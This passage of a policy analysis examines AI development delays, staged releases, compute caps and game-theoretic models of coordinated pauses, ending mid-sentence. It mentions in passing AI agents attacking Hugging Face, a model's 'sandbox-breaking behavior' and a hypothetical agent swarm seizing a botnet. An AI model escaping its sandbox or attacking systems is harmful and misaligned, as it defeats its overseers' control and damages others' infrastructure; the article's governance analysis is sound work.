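His explanation is that Anthropic continued its research. Staff can spend the six weeks improving existing models, testing ideas on small ones and preparing data. When the run begins in January, they can apply whatever they have learned since November, so the model may turn out better than one started on time. The company has also postponed only one run. The 14-day estimate instead assumes that every improvement is delayed until takeoff is over, including those that would have sped up research the most.

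The comparison suggests that a delay's length is a poor measure of its value. The postponement may still have been useful, because the estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Staff who spent those weeks repairing the company's security may have reduced the danger without delaying those capabilities.

### Limits on computing power

A government could instead slow research by limiting the computing power companies may use for it. Lifland favours such caps. Amodei sees more promise in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

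In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, according to IFP, an American think tank. In response, the AI Futures Project proposed, among other measures, that a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code it publishes, with limited exceptions. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5,000 chips would.

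The publication rule saves auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would bear the full cost of the work and share the results with every competitor. Auditors would still have to watch for evasion. For instance, a company could have a customer generate training data with its model and then buy that data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

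The effect of such limits is hard to predict. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. Under the paper's assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, it would then double every eight. Progress from tasks of one working day to tasks of 20 working days would take nearly three years instead of about a year and a half.

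That is a much longer delay than any in Lifland's estimates, but the two are hard to compare. The time-horizon model rules out a takeoff driven by better software alone, the danger that waiting periods are meant to reduce. It also concerns the growth of computing power, whereas a cap of 5% cuts the amount once, and a company that kept buying chips would then resume growth from a lower base.

Better methods can also make up for missing chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power needed to develop each. Among the innovations that needed substantial resources, requirements doubled every year, which suggests that a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. Barnett still doubts that caps would be enough on their own.

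Caps and waits also take effect at different times. A cap slows research at once, because it applies whether people or models do the work. A wait has little effect while models contribute little to research, but its effect grows as they improve. The AI Futures Project modelled a strict wait, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Compared with caps, this allowed faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The group prefers to have the extra time later, when the risk is greater and better models can help with safety research. A long wait therefore has the advantage on timing, but a cap is probably easier to check, because auditors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model is being used for.

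### What a company could get round

Anthropic's rule covers each model "that advances the frontier", in CNA's words, and Amodei's legal version would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Under either wording, small updates might not trigger a wait. Suppose a regulator required a waiting period only when a model scored at least 10% higher than the previous version. A company could release five updates that each raised the score by 9%, for a total increase of 54%, without ever having to wait.

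The regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed the waiting period, so the second update would trigger a new wait. But if the threshold is too low, a minor repair, perhaps to a security flaw, could put a model out of use for 90 days. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule doesn't require measuring improvement, because it depends only on a model's age.

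Even a rule based on age needs a date on which training ended. Developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training, so a company could declare the model finished, begin the waiting period and continue improving the model during it. If every adjustment restarted the wait, a model the company kept repairing might never become available for research. A workable rule would probably need a list of permitted changes and someone outside the company to check them.

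The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Testing whether a new model can find faults in training code, for example, may also lead to better training code. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects regulators to know too little to separate the two. It would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. Dropping them would undercut one purpose of the wait, which is to give people time to study the new model. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work.

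Anthropic's promise also leaves out customers, because it covers only the company's own use of the new model. If Anthropic sold the model during the 14 days, a rival could use it for AI research before Anthropic's own staff could, unless the terms of sale forbade this. Amodei's wording for the law is broad enough to cover customers, because it bars using the model to improve future frontier models and does not limit the ban to the company that built it.

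He would also let a qualified agency substantially extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days. That power would be useful if testers found something alarming near the end of a wait, or if the first waits proved too short to slow anything. But companies could not know in advance how long a wait would last.

### Review before the public gets the model

The American government has considered a waiting period in which officials examine a model before its public release. An early draft provided for 90 days, which the executive order of June 2026 reduced to "up to 30 days". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a review could end after three days. The limit mainly protects developers from a long review and, unlike a fixed waiting period, does not guarantee time for testing.

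Even the full 30 days might not delay a release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk. If officials could examine a model during those months, the developer would lose no time. If they could start only when the developer was ready to launch, it would lose up to 30 days of sales.

China has gone further by requiring companies, since August 2023, to register a generative AI service with the state and pass a security assessment before offering it. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) describes this as the only working system of mandatory approval before release and reports thousands of approved filings by October 2025. American law requires less. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on frontier developers, and the law that replaced it, SB 53, requires them to disclose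 information but not to test their models.

Anthropic's policy framework would add a requirement that the largest developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research), publish the results, and answer to an agency with authority to act on them. In his November essay, Amodei also says the government should be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases.

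The effect of a waiting period depends more on the agency's authority than on the number of days. Zvi points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and doubts that compulsory tests would have any real force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, so the policy a company files may differ from the one it follows. If officials had no power to refuse a release, a 30-day review would do little more than give them advance notice of a model. That notice would still have some value, because they could warn hospitals or banks about a new kind of attack before the model became widely available.

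### Would companies submit worse models sooner?

A compulsory wait before release might also make the released models worse. Qi argues this in a preprint that he labels "Preliminary and incomplete" and that has not been peer reviewed. He imagines two firms, each developing a model that improves with time and does less harm as it improves. Whichever firm releases first takes the larger share of the market. Both would earn more if both took longer, but each fears that the other will go first, so they release too early.

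Qi then adds a compulsory wait. A firm must announce that its model is ready, stop developing it and wait a fixed time before release, much as a drug company cannot change a medicine's formula while regulators review it. Because the order of announcement now decides the order of release, the firms race to announce. Qi concludes that they announce earlier than before, by the full length of the wait. The public gets the models on the same day as it would have without the wait, but the firms have done less work on them.

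In Qi's numerical example, quality after t units of time is 1 − e^(−t), so it rises quickly at first and approaches a maximum of 1, and harm is (1 − quality)². If the first firm gets 70% of the market and there is no rule, both firms release at 0.38, when quality is about 0.32 and harm about 0.47. The best release date for society would be 2.64. If the government imposes a wait of 0.19, the firms stop development at 0.19 and still release at 0.38. Quality then falls to about 0.17 and harm rises to about 0.68.

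The conclusion does not seem to follow from Qi's own assumptions, however. In his formula, a firm that announces at date a earns

e^(−r(a + Δ)) × v × s,

where Δ is the length of the wait, r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income, v is the value of the model at the quality it had reached by date a, and s is the firm's share of the market. The wait reduces the reward for announcing first by the factor e^(−rΔ), and it reduces the reward for announcing second by exactly the same factor. When a firm compares the two, the factor cancels, and its best date for announcing should be the same as its best date for releasing without the rule. In the example, both firms would announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, with quality still at 0.32. The wait would delay the models without making them worse.

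Qi's result holds only if something fixes the release date. For example, a large customer might be choosing a supplier on a set day, or every firm might want to launch before the same holiday season. A firm would then have to submit its model early enough to finish the wait in time. This could well happen for some products, but the danger is narrower than in the preprint, where any compulsory wait does harm.

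Qi says delays backfire only if developers cannot improve the model during the wait, competition is intense, and the advantage of being first comes from announcing the model rather than releasing it. If developers can keep working, he finds that the wait improves the released model. He also acknowledges that a review might be worthwhile if it separated good models from bad ones.

His assumption that better models do less harm holds for some risks but not others. More development time may well reduce false answers and make safeguards harder to break. It may also make a model better at writing malicious software, in which case a firm that stopped development early would release something less dangerous.

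Qi prefers a minimum quality standard to a fixed wait, because firms cannot meet a standard by submitting early. In his model the right standard produces the best outcome for society, but he assumes that the regulator can measure quality exactly. The European Union has repeatedly been delayed in writing the technical standards for its AI Act, and Qi concedes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay anyway. A regulator that chose a fixed wait could let developers repair faults during the review and then test the repaired version, rather than freeze the AI model. Developers would then have less reason to submit early, though retesting would take up some of the 30 days.

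## What does a staged release commit a developer to?

A waiting period ends on a known date, but a staged release often has no timetable. The developer gives a few people access, watches what happens and decides later whether to admit more. Whether this commits the developer to anything depends on what it said beforehand about that decision.

### The steps of access

| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
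|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Some or all of the company's staff | All further use |
| Selected partners | Outside organisations that the developer chooses | Access, but not what the partners have learned |
| Restricted product | Any customer, with some kinds of request blocked | Access; the developer can also tighten the blocks |
| General access | Any customer, with few blocks | Access, though customers who rely on the model will suffer |
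| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Developers do not always take these steps in order, and one model can be at two of them at once. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Any customer can use Fable, but its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests) block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work such as writing exploits, which are code that attacks a software flaw. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests. Organisations that need the blocked functions must apply for Mythos.

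Some models never move past the first step of a staged release. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A developer can reverse the first four steps because the model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* notes that Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos in June 2026 because of American export controls. Withdrawing a model does not undo what customers have already done with it. They may have found a flaw in somebody's software, or saved enough of the model's answers to train another model on them, which is called distillation. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ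 к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Amodei worries less about Anthropic losing business to distillation than about copies that have a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

A developer that releases a model's weights loses all control over the model, because it cannot recall the copies. Classifiers on the developer's own computers no longer screen requests, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing them. Someone else may also release the weights before the developer does. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

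### Keeping a choice open

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a model's weights would be dangerous in public hands. Releasing them is worth 10 if they are harmless and −40 if they are dangerous. Releasing at once is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5 on average, and never releasing is worth 0. Now suppose the developer first spends 1 on a trial with selected partners that shows for certain whether the weights are dangerous, and releases them publicly only if they are harmless. This staged release is worth 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 on average.

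The whole gain from staging comes from letting the developer choose at the end, which a precommitment would normally prevent. Staging therefore suits a developer that does not yet know what it should do, but offers little protection to one that will know and be tempted to do otherwise. If commercial pressure leads the company to release regardless of what the partners find, the staged release is worth −2.5 − 1 = −3.5, which is worse than releasing at once.

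A condition fixed in advance would restore the 6.5 if the developer could not waive it. The condition would have to name a test, a pass mark and a judge the developer could not overrule. The test would also have to be good. If it missed half of the dangerous models, the staged release would be worth only 1.5, even if the developer kept its commitment perfectly.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 is the best-known early example of a staged release. The model could continue a piece of text in fluent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and other deceptive writing. In February 2019 the company therefore released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full version, with about 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November, along with its code, according to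 Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing the weights of successively larger versions, rather than by giving more users access to the same one. It could not recall a version after publishing its weights, so it could only decide what to do with the larger ones it had not yet released. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's researchers explained that the gaps between releases gave them time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

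OpenAI promised little about the last step. In August it said that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change this. Because OpenAI did not say how much misuse would be too much and was the only judge, this was a plan in the sense used earlier.

In the meantime, outside partners studied the models and OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. When it released the full version, OpenAI reported that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or documentation for doing so, and no actual cases. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect. These findings do not show that the delay prevented harm. Misuse might have been rare because the company held back the full version, or because GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. OpenAI also conceded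 that it could not know of every threat.

Other people could also build the model. In August 2019, more than two months before the last stage, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full-sized GPT-2. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep a model of that kind from the public by withholding its own copy. OpenAI acknowledged in November that motivated people could replicate language models without any release.

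Some researchers accused OpenAI at the time of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to win publicity. Tech Trenches repeats the charge, treating GPT-2 as the first in a series of warnings that, at least in 2026, coincided with product launches and fundraising. The blogger admits he cannot prove the timing was deliberate. A warning can attract attention and still be sincere, so the coincidence is weak evidence about motives. Publishing a pass mark in February would have answered the critics better, because they could have checked whether OpenAI released the model for the reason it had given.

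In August, OpenAI judged its own experiment favourably, calling staged release combined with sharing among partners a likely "key foundation of responsible publication in AI". The Brown replication had shown the need for better coordination between developers, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* ends with recommendations for achieving it.

### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

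Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was too risky for general release and that it would first test safeguards on less capable models, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Ships Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic released one such model, Opus 4.7, that month. Quartz (2026) noted that Anthropic described it as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview.

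This committed Anthropic to an order of work, but not to a standard that its safeguards had to meet. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that on 28 May the company said it had made "swift progress" on the safeguards and would release models of Mythos's level to all customers within weeks. It launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the stage ended because Anthropic judged its new safeguards good enough. Goldman (2026) noted in Fortune that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The safeguards may well have been ready, but a company about to sell shares has a strong incentive to think so, and outsiders had no set standard for checking its judgement.

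In October Amodei said that Anthropic had first planned the release for February but held it for four months to strengthen the safeguards. According to Tech Trenches, he estimated that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the public learned of the model only in April, so for about the first half of the delay nobody outside Anthropic could have held the company to it, and customers and rivals had no commitment to rely on.

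The limits on access also failed on the day of the announcement, when the unauthorised group reached Mythos. Each new partner adds accounts and computer systems through which others might reach the model. The developer can at least close an account that is misused, whereas it could not cut off someone who had stolen the weights.

A week after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic no longer decided the next step in its release. On 16 June, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) already referred to a "White House shutdown". General access had resumed by September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could use Fable 5.1 but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1.

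### GPT-6 Astra and the blocked functions

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level in the company's safety framework, and it began releasing the model two days later.

The finding changed how OpenAI released the model but did not stop the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) set out a launch to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. This is a reasonable response if the danger lies mainly in those functions and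 the public can't get round the refusals to use them.

OpenAI had limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to a preview at government request, but it announced Astra's steps itself. The first stage ended on a schedule measured in days. That is long enough to catch crashes and obvious faults, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. For the blocked functions, OpenAI said it planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. That plan does not commit the company to keep the restrictions until the model passes any particular test.

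### Anthropic's hold on general releases

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

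This hold delays only the general release of finished models, so Anthropic could still offer them to partners. Johnson treats the hold and the six-week postponement of pretraining as one delay, but they delay different things, and only the postponement has a fixed end date. The hold lasts until the classifiers meet the standard, which Anthropic both sets and applies.

Fable 5.2 had come out on 9 November, three weeks before the disclosure, and in early testing its classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the new safeguards were just as robust. If so, most of the additional requests blocked by Fable 5.1's classifiers had been false alarms. A developer can consistently relax the blocks on one model while judging them too weak for a stronger one. But an outsider would need the test results for both models and the required score to check whether Anthropic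 had applied a consistent standard.

The hold commits Anthropic to slightly more than OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 did, because Anthropic named the safeguard that has to improve. People would notice if the company released a much more capable model next month without mentioning its classifiers, but they would have to take its word for it if it announced that the classifiers had passed.

### Late for other reasons

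The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, compiled 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 to count how often models were released late in Europe. Its researchers compared each US release with those in the European Union and the United Kingdom, and used public sources to find the most likely reason for each difference.

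Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases (82%). GovAI attributes nine others to causes such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product. The overall EU and UK rates together imply about 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice.

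Data protection law accounted for most of the regulatory cases, especially its rules on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period. Delays became rarer, and no model publicly released in the first five months of 2026 was late in either market. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, nevertheless wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

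GovAI calls the attributions behind the 82% figure tentative, and its report has not been formally peer reviewed. Public explanations for delays come largely from the companies, which would rather blame a regulator than admit that a product was not ready. A delay in Europe may also have several causes, and the figure counts only the main one.

Few of these delays look like commitments. The web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached the EU 71 days after the United States. But European programmers could build applications with it from the same day as American ones, so Anthropic can hardly have been trying to keep a dangerous model out of Europe. A company waiting for a regulator to clarify the law would launch as soon as it got a favourable answer, so it has not ruled out any choice that it was worried it might make later.

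The study also leaves out most deliberate staging, because it compares Europe with the United States. It does not count a model as late if the company withheld it from everyone for four months, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos. Counting commitments would require a different record showing what each developer said, before the delay, about how it would end.

### Who uses the time

The best argument for staged release is that it gives defenders a dangerous ability before attackers have it. Attackers can now move very quickly. Axios reported in June that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the core of Windows. A user who installs the repair the morning after a flaw becomes known may be too late, so defenders benefit from finding and fixing flaws before an equally capable model is on sale.

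Some defenders have made good use of early access. Mozilla's engineers worked with Anthropic throughout 2026 to strengthen the Firefox browser with successive Claude models. One of them, Brian Grinstead, said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find, yet Mythos 5.2 still scored roughly twice as high as the previous version on measures of discovery. His account calls for some caution because he was praising a partner's product in its launch material, but the pattern is plausible. It also suggests that defenders need early access more than once, because each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

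The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) suggests that Glasswing may set a new norm of sharing dangerous capabilities with defenders first, though it presents this as the optimistic reading. The norm suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every user, whereas a hospital with early warning of a new pathogen may need a vaccine that doesn't exist yet.

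A staged release puts those without early access at a disadvantage. In June, Anthropic could not give a clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. A small security firm outside the programme had to use a weaker model than its competitors inside it. By November, Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes and let Claude's enterprise customers use Mythos 5.2 to scan their code without joining one. That helps businesses that can afford an enterprise contract. Smaller firms still benefit when partners repair shared software such as Firefox, but probably nobody has checked the code that only they use.

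Hidden restrictions on a released model can harm outside researchers without their knowledge. Fable 5 at first covertly limited its usefulness for AI research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy the day after launch, according to Goldman. A researcher who measured the model's abilities before the withdrawal might have published results that understated them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also cited national security as a reason for weakening responses to some requests or refusing them, because it did not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI. Anthropic said the restrictions left the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work unaffected. Even if a developer has good reasons to block such requests, it has no good reason to hide the block from people testing the model.

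A staged release probably does more good than harm when the restricted period is short and the cyber risk is clear, since repairing one browser protects millions of people who never had access to the model. The case for it weakens the longer a stage lasts, particularly if those with early access are the developer's paying partners.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Developers usually make this choice themselves, so an auditor who publishes unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model. A board could protect her and admit small firms and academics whom a company has no commercial reason to invite. The proposal covers only the choice of early users. If a developer also let the board decide when the next stage could begin, and could not dismiss its members, the staged release would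 become a precommitment.

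## Can a pause hold if rivals carry on?

A developer can stage the release of its own model without anyone else's agreement. A pause in training is harder to keep up alone, because a rival that carries on may soon have the better model. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when two developers could trust each other to pause and when they would need somebody to enforce the pause.

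### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers each have a new model, and each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to release it now or wait for more testing. The table shows the payoffs for each outcome, with a developer's own first and its rival's second.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| The developer releases alone | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
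| Both release | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by releasing whatever the rival does. Releasing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. Both developers therefore release and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited. A promise from the rival does not change this, but a penalty of more than 1 for releasing makes waiting the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, releasing brings 2.5 if the rival waits and 0.5 if the rival releases, compared with 3 and 1 for waiting.

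In the assurance game, a developer prefers to wait if its rival waits (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and to release if its rival releases (2 rather than 1). If q is the chance that the rival waits, the expected payoff is 4q + (1 − q) for waiting and 3q + 2(1 − q) for releasing, so waiting is better whenever q is above one half. A pause can therefore hold without the threat of a penalty if each developer thinks the other will probably wait.

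Suppose one developer says, "We will wait if you do." In the assurance game the rival can believe this, because a developer that sees its rival waiting would do worse by releasing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer would gain 1 by breaking its word while the rival waited. The rival can work this out, so it will release too. The pledge could succeed there only if a court, a regulator or some other commitment device made it binding. The rival would then get 3 for waiting and 2 for releasing.

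Developers can also sustain a pause if they face each other repeatedly. Suppose each waits before releasing every new model, but stops waiting for good once the other releases early. A developer that releases early gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so waiting is the better choice if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. Frontier companies release models often enough for this to matter. But a company that expects the next model to settle the race for good has no later losses to deter it from releasing early.

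### Which game are the AI companies playing?

Much of the evidence suggests that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that each week of holding back lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. She adds that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts commercial rivals with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to keep research on new DNA techniques from advancing faster than safety measures. Its example of commercial rivalry is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

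The payoffs also depend on how dangerous executives think their own models are. A developer that expects a hasty release to cause an accident that lowers its payoff by more than 1 has the same reason to wait as one that faces a penalty. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

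A company would bear only part of the loss from an accident, so its fear of one may be too weak to make it wait. Legal liability would make it bear more of the loss. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, and Zvi agrees, though both think liability isn't enough by itself.

Between countries there is a further complication, because one side is ahead. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute about a race between a leader and a laggard. The result depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and whether the prize exists at all. There are four possible outcomes:

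- Safe Harmony, in which both pause.
- Preemption, in which both race.
- Trust, in which both would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so.
- Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

Trust is close to the assurance game. The newspaper places Amodei's September plan under Subversion because he assumes that China will not stop and wants export controls to keep it from catching up. In the preprint, Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, American evidence about dangerous models could do more than export controls to bring China into a pause, though the controls might still limit how fast China can sprint.

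### Penalties only for those who promise

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines a milder arrangement than penalising every early release. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. At each step, a developer can follow safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skip them and move s times as fast. If it skips them, it loses all its winnings with probability p, the risk of disaster.

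If both developers skip precautions, they finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − p. The pair does better this way if s(1 − p) is above 1, or equivalently if p is below 1 − 1/s. When p is above 1 − 1/(3s), developers end up taking precautions without any rule. Between these two values, they skip precautions even though both would do better by taking them. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk p is between about 33% and 78%.

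Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. Before each race, a pair could agree to act safely. A developer that broke the agreement lost some speed as punishment, while one that had refused to agree could take risks without punishment. At low risk, most developers refused and took risks. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most successful strategy was to make the agreement, keep it and punish a partner that broke it. At higher risks, developers acted safely without an agreement.

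Punishing all risk-taking worked less well than punishing only developers who broke a safety promise. When punishment slowed the punisher little and the target a lot, punishing all risk-taking also stopped developers from taking risks that would have benefited the pair. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers promised safety and broke their word. Results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

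The voluntary system works partly because developers who are willing to promise safety will take risks if their partner refuses to promise it, so refusing gives the partner no advantage over them. This supports conditional pledges backed by a real sanction. It gives weaker support to leaving companies free to opt out, because the only loss from a disaster in the model is the careless developer's winnings. An engineered virus would also harm people who had no share in the prize. If the model counted their losses, the range of risks in which speed is best would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing.

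### What would start and end a joint pause

Proposals for developers to hold back together differ in what would start the delay and what would end it. Two came from researchers. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published *Coordinated Pausing* in 2023. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

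| Proposal | What starts the delay | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories agree to stop at once | At least six months pass |
| Coordinated pausing, 2023 | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Precautions meet a set safety standard |
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | The treaty takes effect | Researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, and other conditions hold |
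| Anthropic's call, June 2026 | Models come close to building their successors, and other developers join in | Safety work has had time to catch up |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | A later decision, once governments have the tools | Left for later |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | Evaluators start at once; limits on speed follow an agreement | Evaluators confirm that developers have taken adequate time |
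| Capability thresholds, November 2026 | A model reaches an agreed level | Safeguards reach the standard for that level |

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model failed a test would tell the others, and they would pause related work too. The first developer would then not fall behind the others by disclosing the failure. But each company would have a reason to resist tests that could stop the whole industry, so someone other than the developers would probably have to choose and run them. Alaga and Schuett considered versions ranging from a voluntary arrangement to a legal requirement.

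Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown coordinated among companies and governments came from Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute. Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* quotes them as writing that the world would benefit from having "the option" of a slowdown or a temporary halt, but they did not promise to stop. The company said it would spend the following months meeting governments, researchers and rivals to find out whether a slowdown could work in practice. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". As a conditional pledge without a penalty, the call could hold only if the companies were in something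 like the assurance game.

In July, more than 1,300 AI company employees appealed to the American government in "Pacing the Frontier" for an international effort to prepare for a possible slowdown, but not for a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed them. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the risks proved overblown. This is sensible, but it creates an option to slow down, not a precommitment. Someone would still have to decide to use that option, possibly when the pressure to continue was strongest.

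In September Amodei proposed three steps: placing evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wanted an antitrust waiver for the second step, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop products. The New Indian Express reports that he set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

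The draft treaty is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train a new model on their scale. The treaty also restricts research towards superintelligence. It might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues suggest leaders might also require progress on unemployment and concentration of power before ending it.

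### Why not stop at a threshold?

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits on capability that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor and understand their models better. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The formula is

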